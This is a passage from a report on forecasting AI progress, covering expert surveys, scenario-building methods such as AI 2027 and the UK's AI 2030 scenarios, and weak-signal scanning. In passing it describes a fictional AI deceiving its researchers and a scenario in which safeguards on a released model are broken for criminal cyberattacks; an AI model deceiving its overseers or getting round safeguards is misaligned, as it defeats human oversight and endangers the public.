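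| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
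| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasters were almost exactly right on two benchmarks, too high on one and too low on two. OpenAI's o3 model raised the FrontierMath record to 24% soon after the survey opened, so anyone who answered late could take that into account.

Epoch AI found the error on revenue most striking. The survey's starting figure was out of date, but that does not fully explain the error. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, which would have given at most $19.2 billion from the correct figure of about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024, but revenue grew 4.8 times. The underestimate is surprising because most respondents had found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter and social media posts, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. They also overestimated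 how much the public would worry about technology, so they did not underestimate everything outside the laboratory. Epoch AI suggests that they had poorer data on AI's effects than on benchmarks.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Most surveys question a new group each time, so a change in the average may come from a change in who answered. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced LEAP, a project that questions the same people every month. The Forecasting Research Institute runs it with 339 experts, alongside superforecasters and members of the public.

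The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 in which panellists rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale. On that scale, 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Among panellists who had also answered nine months earlier, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

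In the same round, the median date for AGI was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. Both dates assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert considered 80% likely. The experts' overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore about 40% (0.8 × 0.5). It reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, halfway between their figures of 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. That puts their unconditional median in the late 2050s, though the calculation is rough because it combines medians from different questions.

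In later rounds, participants forecast AI's effects. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. The most recent round, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, covers benefits and links rapid progress to a ten-year rise in life expectancy.

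The panel's short-range forecasts have mostly underestimated how fast AI would progress. In April 2026, AI could complete 1.5-hour software tasks with 80% success, and the median expert expected that length to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. A model reached 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the round closed. The previous summer, experts in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gave a 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, with a computer-checked proof.

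Other groups made the same mistake. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers whose median date for such a solution was about 2054. Todd, who is also on the panel, had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath at the end of 2026, but it scored 94% by September. In early 2025 Todd did not know whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, and often chose a figure halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. As with growth of 8.5%, the halfway figure matched neither trend. Most forecasters were right, however, that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or GDP.

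### How wording changes the answers

According to Sarma and colleagues, the framing of a question can shift the estimated date of advanced AI by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same. For example, a survey can ask for the year by which an event becomes 50% likely, or for the probability that it happens within 20 years. Answers to the two questions should be consistent but often are not.

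Organisers can also misread the answers. The first LEAP report asked experts what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid progress" as the best description of AI at the end of 2030. The average answer was 23%, which the institute at first presented as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But an expert who was sure that 23% of the panel would choose that description, and that the rest would choose another, would give rapid progress almost no chance of winning a majority. The institute changed the report's text after readers objected.

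Even a clear question can leave out the event a planner cares about. On 12 June 2026, two days after the LEAP round on risks closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The order did not count as restricting a release, because the models were already public. A company that wants to know whether it might suddenly lose access to a model needs a question that covers such orders.

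### From near questions to distant ones

There is little evidence that the people who forecast next year best will also forecast 2045 best. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, accuracy on the resolved questions barely correlated with views on long-term risk, so picking the most accurate forecasters would hardly change the long-range answer. Epoch AI likewise found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast 2025 about as accurately as people who expected it later. In Tetlock's study, the nuclear specialists gave lower and more accurate probabilities of nuclear war over 10 and 25 years than the other forecasters, but the two groups nearly agreed on the next 100 years, at 40% and 42%.

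The connection is weak partly because next year's benchmark scores depend mainly on trends that everyone can see, while the date of an end state depends on barriers that may not matter yet. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) adds that forecasters get slow feedback on questions about the distant future, and that good short-term substitutes for those questions are hard to find.

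Defenders of near-term questions reply that such questions at least show who is calibrated, meaning that events they give an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time. In January 2026, the forecaster who predicted a 24-hour time horizon also named five tasks that AI had an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year and five that it had a 20% chance of doing. A calibrated forecaster would expect AI to do about four of the first group and one of the second. Planned Obsolescence (2026) reviewed the predictions in mid-August. AI had clearly done two of the easier tasks, including getting a perfect score at the Mathematical Olympiad, and had probably done a third. It had arguably done one of the harder tasks, producing research worthy of a leading mathematics journal, but was far from being able to organise a wedding for 100 guests.

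The tally was compatible with good calibration, although the forecaster judged that AI was achieving tasks 30% to 50% faster than expected. The forecaster did not think this automatically justified raising the probabilities of far more extreme events, partly because tasks that are easy to specify are also easier for AI. Five questions are also weak evidence.

A planner can use forecasters' answers to short-term questions to identify those who are badly overconfident and give their long-term forecasts less weight. To judge the remaining forecasts, the planner has to compare the arguments about what will speed progress up or hold it back.

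### Choosing a procedure

A survey suits a planner who needs to know quickly how widely opinion varies or how it is changing. The planner should ask the same people the same question each time and report the spread as well as the median. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* compared five kinds of forecaster and found that every group had moved its dates earlier, but none seemed especially reliable, so a planner should not rely on a single group.

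A Delphi study is worth the extra time when different specialists each know part of the answer. In the backcasting example on medicines, chemists, trial managers and regulators would each see different delays. The experts' written reasons are often more useful than the final number, because the planner can check them later.

A forecasting tournament is justified when an organisation faces the same kind of decision repeatedly and can write dozens of questions that will be settled within a year or two. AI forecasters are a cheap alternative for such questions. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that by July 2026 AI forecasters were statistically level with skilled people on the ForecastBench test. But Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* points out that most of the test's resolved questions are short-range. AI forecasters have also underestimated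 AI progress, just as people have, according to Astral Codex Ten.

A small organisation can combine the cheaper parts of all three. It could ask eight or ten informed people, including some outsiders, for anonymous probabilities, circulate their reasons once, and take the median of the revised answers. If it includes several questions that will be settled within a year, it can score each person's accuracy before repeating the exercise.

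## Building the scenarios

Scenarios join the planner's list of stages, range of rates and experts' probabilities into accounts of what might happen. The two main ways to build them are to combine uncertainties into a set of contrasting futures, or to write a single dated path from the present. The first suits a government that wants to test policies under widely different conditions, and the second suits someone who needs to know what would happen first and what that would lead to.

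### The two-axis grid

The two-axis grid is the simplest way to combine uncertainties. Suppose a government is planning for AI in 2035. Its experts choose two critical uncertainties: whether AI improves quickly or slowly, and whether organisations adopt it widely or narrowly. The four possible combinations are the grid's scenarios.

The grid leaves out all but two uncertainties. A group that starts with five could draw ten grids (5 × 4 ÷ 2), so much of the result depends on which two it chooses as axes. Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026), in *Polyscene*, add that workshop participants consider only the factors they have time for and drift towards familiar futures, and that organisations cannot repeat the exercise every time conditions change.

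Planners may also neglect some corners of the grid. Abdelwahed and colleagues use a simplified version of Shell's 1972 exercise, in which oil producers either act together or do not, and the Middle East is either at war or at peace. They develop only two of the four outcomes. One of the two they leave out, united producers in a peaceful region, is the future Shell's own trend projection assumed. A workshop using the AI grid might likewise dismiss fast progress with narrow adoption, although Narayanan and Kapoor expect something close to it.

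Each corner also describes only 2035, so it does not show whether adoption became wide in 2028 or in 2034.

### Morphological and cross-impact analysis

Morphological analysis can handle more than two uncertainties by striking out contradictory combinations of outcomes. Five uncertainties with two outcomes each give 32 combinations (2⁵), and ten give 1,024. A thousand scenarios are too many to read, so analysts check pairs of outcomes for contradictions instead. Five uncertainties give only 40 pairs, and rejecting a pair rules out the eight combinations that contain it.

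This method classifies each pair as possible or impossible, while cross-impact analysis also accounts for how strongly one development affects another. In its original form, experts estimate the probability of each event and how that probability would change if another event happened. Comparing these estimates can expose contradictions. Suppose an expert gives AI a 50% chance of completing month-long software projects by 2028, and a 90% chance of causing mass layoffs of programmers by 2030 if it does. The chance of layoffs must then be at least 45% (0.5 × 0.9), so if the expert has put it at 40%, they have to change one of the three figures.

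A later version, cross-impact balance, replaces the probabilities with scores for how strongly one factor pushes another towards a particular state. In an invented example, rapid improvement in AI pushes organisations towards wide adoption with a score of 2, and a public backlash pushes them towards narrow adoption with a score of 3. Wide adoption tends to cause a backlash, and narrow adoption lets it fade. The method keeps a combination of states only if every factor is in the state that the others, taken together, push it towards most strongly.

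| Adoption | Public response | What the pushes favour |
|---|---|---|
| Wide | Acceptance | Backlash |
| Wide | Backlash | Narrow adoption |
| Narrow | Backlash | Acceptance |
| Narrow | Acceptance | Wide adoption |

All four combinations fail, yet a country could pass through each in turn. Abdelwahed and colleagues point out more generally that cross-impact balance and morphological analysis return end states, not sequences of events. Planners studying intermediate stages should therefore look at the rejected combinations too, because some may describe temporary but important conditions.

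### From 32 futures to five

In 2023 the UK's Government Office for Science combined workshops with morphological analysis to prepare for an international summit on AI safety. Its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) drew on more than 70 experts. The office first identified 27 uncertainties and grouped them into five: capability, ownership and access, safety, use, and geopolitics. It then gave each of the five two extreme outcomes for 2030, a simplification it called "unrealistically binary" but necessary.

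The 32 combinations were too many to write up, so the office tested each outcome against every other and eliminated combinations that were implausible or incoherent. This left 13. Experts then voted for diverse and interesting scenarios, which helped choose the final five.

The office wanted to use the scenarios to test new policies, so it assumed no new action by the UK government and excluded any scenario that was largely benign. All five scenarios are therefore difficult futures, but this is not evidence that the real future will be difficult.

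The June 2026 revision, *AI Scenarios 2030*, kept the method but rewrote all the evidence. By then, according to the office's figures, AI's time horizon for software tasks had grown to 12 hours, from about four minutes in March 2024. The revision made job losses a sixth uncertainty, separate from adoption, because people can use AI widely without losing work to it. It also placed each scenario on a scale from 1 to 5 for each uncertainty. Using only the two extremes of each scale would give 64 combinations, and using all five points would give 15,625, but the office again published five scenarios. One of them, "Augmented Growth", was entirely new. It describes a booming economy in which people stay involved in most tasks, and adding it gives the set a better balance of risks and opportunities.

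Two of the revised scenarios, Slow Burn and Open Frontier, show why it is worth combining uncertainties. Both score 1 for capability. In Slow Burn, limited adoption and good defences contain most of the harm. In Open Frontier, freely available models nearly match the best private ones, so many more companies and countries benefit, but criminals also gain powerful tools. A planner who looked only at capability would put both societies at the same stage.

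The office acknowledges that its scenarios generally assume that better AI leads to wider adoption, though the two could diverge. Even its lowest capability score, 1, describes AI much more capable than that of mid-2026. Such AI supports scientific discoveries but cannot drive breakthroughs by itself.

### Nine yes-or-no questions

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, applied morphological analysis to a longer list between August 2024 and April 2025. Its staff identified 25 factors that could change major decisions about AI and kept nine that seemed reasonably independent of one another. They turned each of the nine into a yes-or-no question with a definition, much like a milestone. For example, AI research counts as automated if AI agents can make the whole process at least three times as fast.

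Nine such questions have 512 combinations (2⁹). The centre published four rules for excluding some of them:

- If AI cannot automate AI research, exclude worlds that lack a reliable way to align very advanced AI with its developer's goals, because the problem would be less urgent.
- If AI cannot automate AI research, exclude an AI arms race between the United States and China.
- If there is no international safety agreement, one developer cannot be a clear year ahead while America's lead over China is narrow.
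- If powerful models are free to download, exclude worlds without large-scale misuse.

These rules leave 210 combinations, by this report's count, not the centre's. They link the questions into three groups and leave one question ungrouped.

| Questions | Combinations before the rules | After |
|---|---|---|
| Automated research, alignment method, arms race | 8 | 5 |
| Clear front-runner, narrow US lead, safety agreement | 8 | 7 |
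| Downloadable models, guardrails against misuse | 4 | 3 |
| Economically useful AI agents | 2 | 2 |
| All nine | 512 | 210 |

In the first group, all four combinations of the other two answers are possible if research is automated, but only one is possible if it isn't, which gives five. No question appears in two groups, so the total is 5 × 7 × 3 × 2 = 210. The centre words two of the rules inconsistently. For instance, its explanation of the last rule excludes worlds without misuse, while the formula beside it excludes worlds with misuse. Either version removes one combination in four, so the total stays the same.

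The centre's staff then used their judgement to reduce the 210 combinations to about ten, the number they thought readers could manage. They grouped similar worlds and asked which differences would matter to policymakers. The formal rules also relied on judgement. The centre considers it plausible that downloadable models would not lead to large-scale misuse, but it left out such worlds because misuse was more relevant to policy. The first rule, as written, also removes any world where AI can neither automate research nor be reliably aligned, which was the situation in April 2025. Presumably the centre meant to merge such worlds with similar ones.

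A panel of 20 experts reviewed the drafts. The arms-race scenario originally led to acute conflict. After the panel's comments, the centre added an ending in which the rivalry lasts for years without open war.

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* presents five scenarios with two endings each. The analysis used nine dimensions, but readers get something close to a two-axis grid, with the scenarios sorted by whether progress is fast or gradual and whether one developer dominates or several compete.

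### Letting a computer choose the set

In October 2026, Abdelwahed and colleagues proposed using a program, Polyscene, to choose the scenarios. An analyst lists the events that could happen, what each requires, and what each actor wants. The program then searches for sequences of events and returns one story for every outcome it can reach within a set number of events. The researchers call this a diversity problem because the aim is to find as many different outcomes as possible. Two stories count as different only if they end with different answers to the analyst's main questions.

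The program also applies rules of plausibility and consistency. For example, an actor must have a reason for each action, and an embargo in the Shell case cannot continue after the oil producers have split. Each story must also affect something the organisation cares about and end differently from what the organisation expects. The set therefore leaves out the expected future, and a planner has to add it.

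The researchers tried the program on six countries: China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States. They described relations on 1 January 2021 mainly from news data and allowed five events per story. The six countries form 15 pairs, so there are 32,768 (2¹⁵) possible combinations of wars. The program returned eight of these combinations, and across those eight, five pairs went to war at least once. By January 2026, three of those five pairs had fought (Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States), and none of the other ten pairs had.

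Five pairs picked at random would have included all three wars only about 2% of the time. But seven pairs were already classed as hostile or tense in the news data, and all three wars came from those seven, so a simple list of bad relationships would have done nearly as well. The researchers also wrote the rules after the wars, and they present the comparison as an illustration, not a separate test. The events in the stories are less convincing than the outcomes. In one story, Ukraine asks Iran for support and threatens Russia before Russia attacks.

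The limit on events is a serious problem for gradual change. In a second trial, on shipping, the program missed the factory stoppages that followed attacks in the Red Sea. A factory stopped only after several late deliveries had used up its stock, which took more than five events. The program would have the same difficulty with a technology that develops through many small advances. It would also treat Wack's "phantom" scenarios as duplicates, since they differ in timing but end the same way. An analyst could partly avoid this by asking what stage the technology has reached by a particular year.

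### Writing one path from the present

The second way to build a scenario starts from today. In *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo (2021) observed that most writers choose an ending and arrange the story to reach it, whereas real events run from past to future. To follow that order, Kokotajlo first wrote as realistic a history of 2022 as possible, then took that year as given, asked what would follow in 2023, and repeated the process up to 2026.

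The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* used the same approach with a larger team. The writers covered the period up to mid-2025, then each following period until they reached an ending, and then scrapped the draft and started again. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out the decisions of companies and governments, and on comments from more than 100 readers.

Manuel, a member of an online forum, reposted the opening chapters, which show how each period leads to the next:

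- In late 2025 a fictional company, OpenBrain, builds data centres that can train a model with a thousand times the computing power used for GPT-4. It designs the model to be especially good at AI research.
- In early 2026 the model helps OpenBrain improve its algorithms 50% faster. Anyone who stole it could gain nearly as much speed.
- In mid-2026 China, which is short of computing power, merges its leading research groups. Its spies could probably steal a model only once, so its leaders must decide whether to take this one or wait for a better one.
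- In January 2027 OpenBrain's next model triples the pace of work on algorithms.
- In February 2027 China steals that model.

In each period, someone gains an ability or a motive that explains what happens next. The writers can also calculate some effects. They attribute about half of AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to more computing power, so improving algorithms 50% faster raises the overall pace by about 25%, and improving them three times as fast doubles the overall pace.

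AI 2027 relies heavily on extending trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores for its forecast through the end of 2026. From 2027, AI speeds up research enough in the scenario to change those trends, so it treats the later dates as much less certain. By its estimate, that year's developments could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, taking as little as ten weeks or as long as five years.

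The year in the title, 2027, was the writers' mode (the single most likely year) when the scenario came out, and their medians were somewhat later. In an invented example, a forecaster gives an event a 15% chance of happening in 2027, 12% in 2028, 10% in 2029, 8% in 2030 and 6% in 2031. The most likely year is 2027, but the total does not pass 50% until 2031, so the median is 2031. A planner who took 2027 as the median would be four years early.

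### Where to put the branches

Writers can split a scenario into branches to compare outcomes. In AI 2027, researchers discover that the AI has been deceiving them, and the people in charge must decide whether to slow down or race ahead (TBPN Digest, *AI 2027 scenario*, 2025). The AI Futures Project completed one ending first, then wrote a more hopeful one from roughly the same premises.

The Centre for Future Generations also drafted its scenarios year by year and reused the same opening up to the event that separated them. In its Plateau scenario, that event is a huge training run in 2027. In one ending, the new model is disappointing, investors withdraw, and people gradually find good uses for the AI they already have. In the other, the model works, and a rival releases a similar model for anyone to download. A group of researchers then breaks the released model's safeguards, and criminals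 use the altered versions to attack computer systems.

The AI 2027 branch depends on a decision that people could try to influence. The Plateau branch depends mainly on a technical result that nobody can choose, so a government can only prepare for both outcomes. It helps to label each branch as a decision or a technical result. Writers also have to limit the number of branches, because three successive two-way branches already produce eight endings.

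### Detail and likelihood

A long path is usually unlikely to happen exactly as written. If it has ten independent steps, each with a 90% chance, the whole path has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰). With 20 steps, the chance is 12%. Real steps are often related, which can make the path more likely, though never more likely than its least likely step. If all ten steps depended on whether AI could speed up its own research, they might nearly always happen together, and the path could be almost as likely as a single step.

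People often feel that adding details makes a story more likely, because details make it easier to imagine. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman studied this error, called the conjunction fallacy. In 1982 they asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would break off relations. The second group gave the higher probability, although the second outcome includes the first and so cannot be more likely.

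Dated paths are especially open to this error. Kokotajlo had to make things up to give *What 2026 looks like* the level of detail he wanted. The story in AI 2027 depends on AI speeding up AI research, but it could easily do without the protest by 10,000 people in Washington. Writers could help by separating the steps the ending depends on from details that only illustrate the story.

Defenders of the method reply that a path can be useful without being probable. A hospital may practise for a fire on its third floor. The next fire will probably start somewhere else, but the drill can still reveal a locked door. Kokotajlo similarly argued that trying to write a concrete example can teach the writer, for example, that an outcome is more or less plausible than it seemed.

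Such a path may also stay fairly close to events. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that someone who did not know when Kokotajlo's essay was published could take it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the next four years. The blog's writer helped write AI 2027, so he is not neutral, but critics agreed about the technical predictions. One success is weak evidence of how often the method works, and readers can now check AI 2027 against events too.

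Inference Magazine's review of *AI 2027* recommends reading the scenario both as a step-by-step forecast and as speculative fiction. Readers should expect to check the dates and probabilities of a scenario presented as its writers' best guess, but a scenario presented as a rehearsal only has to be possible and to expose weaknesses in a plan.

### Whether to attach probabilities

Scenario builders disagree about whether to say how likely each scenario is. The Centre for Future Generations considered estimating likelihoods but decided against it, because it wanted policymakers to examine every possibility and the decisions that could lead to it. The UK office also declined to estimate likelihoods. Abdelwahed and colleagues consider a scenario plausible if it can happen, even if it is unlikely, and say that ranking scenarios would favour familiar futures. They contrast their program with IBM's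 Scenario Planning Advisor, which uses experts' estimates of likelihood to rank the stories it generates.

The argument for giving scenarios probabilities is that people need them to decide how much to spend. Suppose a retraining scheme costs £10 million and would save £50 million if AI caused mass layoffs, but nothing otherwise. It is worth the money, on average, if the chance of mass layoffs is above 20%. Without a stated probability, readers can't tell whether to fund the scheme, and they may supply their own figure. They might assume, for example, that each of five scenarios has a 20% chance. The UK's original set deliberately excluded benign futures, so readers who assumed this would conclude that a difficult future was certain.

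However, many scenario sets cannot be given meaningful probabilities. The UK office says the real future may combine parts of several scenarios or move from one to another. Probabilities add up to 100% only if the outcomes cover everything that could happen and do not overlap. Classes that cover ranges of progress, like the OECD's, come closer to meeting this condition.

A reasonable compromise is to leave the stories unranked and assign probabilities to their milestones. Experts can estimate the chance of mass layoffs by 2030 without deciding which story would cause them. They also don't need to agree on a figure. If one expert says 30% and another says 60%, both estimates are above the 20% at which the retraining scheme pays for itself.

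### Holding society still

Both methods can produce a scenario in which technology changes but people hardly respond. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) criticises two recent accounts of "gradual disempowerment" for this. In such accounts, a series of smaller harms or losses of influence slowly leaves people unable to control their economy, culture and government. Jedlička objects that the writers extend current trends but assume people's attitudes will stay much the same. The accounts include feedback that makes the danger grow, but none that slows it down.

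Jedlička proposes asking instead how people would interpret each change and what they would do about it. Customers who believe their bank is failing can cause it to fail by withdrawing their money. Similarly, workers who believe AI caused layoffs may organise against it, even if the real cause was a bad business decision. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and demanded limits on AI. Reactions would also vary with each country's laws and institutions. Some people may become attached to AI companions and defend them, while others may resent a machine telling them what to do.

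Jedlička calls one possible result a "social singularity", a sudden change in society that happens because people expect very powerful AI. This change might come before the technology and might delay or prevent it.

The criticism also applies to some of the scenario sets. The Centre for Future Generations considered a question about public backlash but left it out of the nine because it judged that backlash mainly affected other factors. The UK office deliberately left out new government policy, which makes sense for testing policies but makes the scenarios poor descriptions of what would probably happen. Its scenarios do include some public reaction. In Slow Burn, populist parties campaign against AI and discourage some organisations from using it.

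Planners also have a historical reason not to assume that resistance will succeed. Jedlička acknowledges that machine-breaking often had only a short-lived direct effect, and that a gradual scenario could unfold much as described for a long time before unrest interrupted it. Jedlička does not offer a systematic procedure for building scenarios, but a writer of dated paths can adapt the method by asking, at the end of each period, who has gained, who has lost and what each group is able to do, then starting the next period with their response.

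### Combining the two methods

A planner can use combinations to choose a few different futures, then write a dated path to each. In the invented example below, a labour ministry varies the pace of AI and the public's response. The dates in the first row come from the earlier calculation for software projects that take a person a month. The other dates are assumptions.

| Stage | Fast | Slow | Contested |
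|---|---|---|---|
| AI completes month-long software projects 80% of the time | May 2028 | October 2029 | May 2028 |
| Half of software companies regularly give AI such projects | 2030 | 2034 | 2036 |
| The number of software jobs has fallen by a quarter | 2032 | 2039 | Not by 2040 |

The Fast and Contested paths are identical until 2029. In the Contested path, strikes follow the first large layoffs, and a new law makes companies liable for faults in software that no person has checked. Companies then keep more programmers to check the AI's work.

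If the ministry needs three years to set up a retraining scheme, it must begin by 2029 in the Fast path and by 2036 in the Slow one. These deadlines are seven years apart, although the dates when AI can do the work are only 17 months apart. In the Contested path, the ministry might do better to train people to check software.

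## Finding early advances

The labour ministry may have to commit to retraining before it can tell the Fast path from the Contested one, so it has to look for early hints, such as a first small strike over AI or an insurer that refuses to cover unchecked software. Planners call these early, ambiguous hints weak signals, and they call the organised search for them horizon scanning.

### Weak signals and graded responses

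The management scholar Igor Ansoff introduced the idea of weak signals after the oil crisis. In *Managing Strategic Surprise by Response to Weak Signals* (1975), he pointed out that most of the firms caught out by the crisis had modern planning systems. Commentators had blamed a lack of such systems when crises hit large companies in the 1950s and 1960s. A firm that waits for information good enough for a full plan will meet one crisis after another, but if it accepts vague information, it cannot make the plan specific.

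Ansoff's solution was for the firm to match its response to how much it knows. *Numbers, quantification, and the amplification of weak strategic signals* (Mankelwicz and Kitahara) lists Ansoff's five levels of knowledge and counts levels 1 and 2 as weak signals. The table applies these levels to the labour ministry, with invented examples.

| Level of knowledge | What the ministry knows | Response in proportion |
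|---|---|---|
| 1. Something may be changing | Programmers say the latest AI tools feel different | Ask someone to follow the subject |
| 2. The source of the change | AI agents can write whole programs | Find out which towns depend on routine programming |
| 3. The nature, size and timing of the effects | Large firms are hiring a third fewer junior programmers | Make training budgets easier to move |
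| 4. The possible responses | Retraining and wage insurance could both help | Draft plans and run trials |
| 5. The likely result of each response | Trials show how many trainees find work | Launch the better scheme |

The early responses take few resources and are easy to reverse, so the ministry loses little if the change never comes. *Weak Signals in Organizational Futures Learning* (Hiltunen, 2010) finds Ansoff's full scheme complex, partly because a signal's strength is hard to judge, and notes that Ansoff gave no example of an organisation using it. The principle of matching the response to the strength of the signal is still useful, because the ministry can tell without an exact measure that a rumour justifies an afternoon's reading but not a new programme.

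*Unifying weak signals definitions to improve construct understanding* (van Veen and Ortt, 2021) collects 68 definitions of weak signals from 152 papers and combines them into one. It defines a signal's weakness as its distance from what the recipient already knows and believes. The same news can therefore be a strong signal to a mathematician who uses AI every day and a weak one to a minister.

Hiltunen separates how visible a signal is, how far the underlying change has gone, and how people interpret it. *System Implementation for the Detection of Weak Signals of the Future* (Griol-Barres, Milla and Millet) gives the example of the clothing chain H&M, which sold old clothes as "vintage". Newspapers covered this widely, but only 1% of H&M's shops were doing it. Anyone who counted articles without checking the shops would have overestimated the change.

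### What organisations filter out

Ansoff described three filters that keep information out of decisions. One is the surveillance filter, which excludes information from places where an organisation doesn't look. According to *How Vigilant Companies Gain an Edge in Turbulent Times* in MIT Sloan Management Review, most managers scan only familiar sources, and IBM failed to anticipate the rise of personal computers because the signs came from outside its managers' focus.

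The mentality filter consists of people's beliefs. Steve Ballmer, who ran Microsoft, saw a video of the first iPhone's launch in 2007 and dismissed the phone as too expensive and inconvenient. Van Veen and Ortt explain that he did not know about the subscription model that would help it spread.

The power filter operates when managers ignore or delay news that would make them less important. The head of a programming division, for instance, has a reason to play down a report that AI can do the division's work. *Filters of weak signals hinder foresight* (Ilmola and Kuusi, 2006) notes that some firms get round this by tolerating "bootlegging", in which a few enthusiasts develop an idea without their managers' full knowledge until its promise is clear.

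In 2004, Ilmola and Kuusi also tested ways of opening the filters at an energy company, where 130 managers and experts submitted 342 observations about the business. A focused question about new opportunities drew about a quarter fewer observations than an open question about challenges to the company's strategy, but the range of subjects was similar. Discussion made more difference than the choice of question. Two groups that had answered the open question went on to describe possible futures, using observations that did not fit the company's strategy. People who worked alone online covered an average of 8.7 issues in each description, while the group that met in workshops covered four because its members deleted whatever did not fit. The test involved only one company, and the researchers did not check which observations later proved important.

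Their procedure also protects unpopular observations. Everyone submits observations anonymously and then rates a random selection of other people's for relevance. The analysts look for items with a low average rating and wide disagreement, because the few people who rate such an item highly may know something that the others do not. Suppose ten people use a scale from 1 to 10, and all of them give a 3 to a report about a new office tool. Eight give a 1 to a report that an insurer will not cover AI-written software, and two give it a 10. The insurance report averages 2.8, so a ranking by average would put it below the office tool. But its standard deviation, which measures disagreement, is 3.6, compared with 0 for the office tool.

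### A scanning procedure

A research council that wanted early warning of AI doing original mathematics could have set up a scan in mid-2025 in five steps:

1. Choose the sources and write them down. The council might follow new research papers, AI companies' announcements, the online list of problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and a dozen working mathematicians, including some who doubt AI. Futurists whom Hiltunen surveyed valued personal contacts above every other source, though this was their opinion and not a test of which sources had given the earliest warnings.
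2. Set an intake rule. The council could accept any report that AI has done something in mathematics for the first time, if the report names the problem and outsiders can check the result. The rule should not ask whether the item is likely to matter, because that would bring the mentality filter back in.
3. Record each item on the day it arrives. The entry should give the claim, who has checked it, how much people helped, and what the scanner thinks it implies. Human help matters because, as *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports, a public register of AI's work on Erdős problems has more entries for collaboration with people, literature searches and formalisation (translating proofs into code that a computer can check) than for AI solving problems alone.
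4. Cluster the items by the change they point to, and count events, not reports. Twenty articles about one proof are one event. Even separate events may have a common origin. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) lists 50 claims that AI had settled an open problem, and 14 of them concern Erdős's problems, which are easy to find online.
5. Review the clusters every three months. Members should rate them alone before they meet, then decide whether to drop each one, keep watching or investigate. They should also reread a random sample of rejected items, since otherwise they cannot know what the intake rule is missing.

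People can follow a few dozen sources this way, but not every paper in a field. *A systematic literature review of weak signal identification and evolution* (Zhao, Tang and He, 2023) recommends automating more of the detection so that staff can spend their time on decisions.

### Finding rare words that spread quickly

One automatic method looks for words that are still rare but growing quickly. Yoon developed it for web news in 2012, and Griol-Barres and colleagues later extended it to scientific papers and social media. An analyst collects documents from several years, removes common words such as "the", and calculates each remaining word's degree of visibility in each year:

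> visibility = (T / N) × (1 − w × (n − j))

Here T is the number of times the word appears in year j, N is the number of documents from that year, and n is the number of years. The time weight w, usually 0.05, makes recent years count for more. A second measure, the degree of diffusion, uses the same formula but replaces T with the number of documents that contain the word.

The analyst then calculates each word's average yearly growth and draws a map for each measure, with frequency on one axis and growth on the other. Words that are rare but growing fast on both maps are candidate weak signals, and words that are common and growing fast on both are strong signals.

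The example below uses invented counts from 1,000 mathematics papers a year. It covers three years, so the yearly weights are 0.90, 0.95 and 1. "Autoformalisation" means using AI to turn an ordinary proof into code that a computer can check.

| Word | Uses each year | Visibility each year | Average growth | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| autoformalisation | 10, 20, 40 | 0.009, 0.019, 0.040 | 111% | Weak signal |
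| agent | 400, 600, 900 | 0.36, 0.57, 0.90 | 58% | Strong signal |
| theorem | 800, 800, 800 | 0.72, 0.76, 0.80 | 5% | No signal |

The visibility of "autoformalisation" rises 4.4-fold in two years. The square root of 4.4 is about 2.1, so visibility grows by an average of 111% a year. If all 40 uses in the third year came from one long paper, the term's diffusion that year would be only 0.001, and the term would probably not qualify on the second map.

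The calculation has two weaknesses. First, the time weight raises every word's growth by the same factor, so it cannot change which words grow fastest. It also makes "theorem" appear to grow by 5% although its use is flat. Second, a word that nobody used in the first year has no growth rate, because the calculation would divide by zero. Analysts need to list these words separately, since they are the newest.

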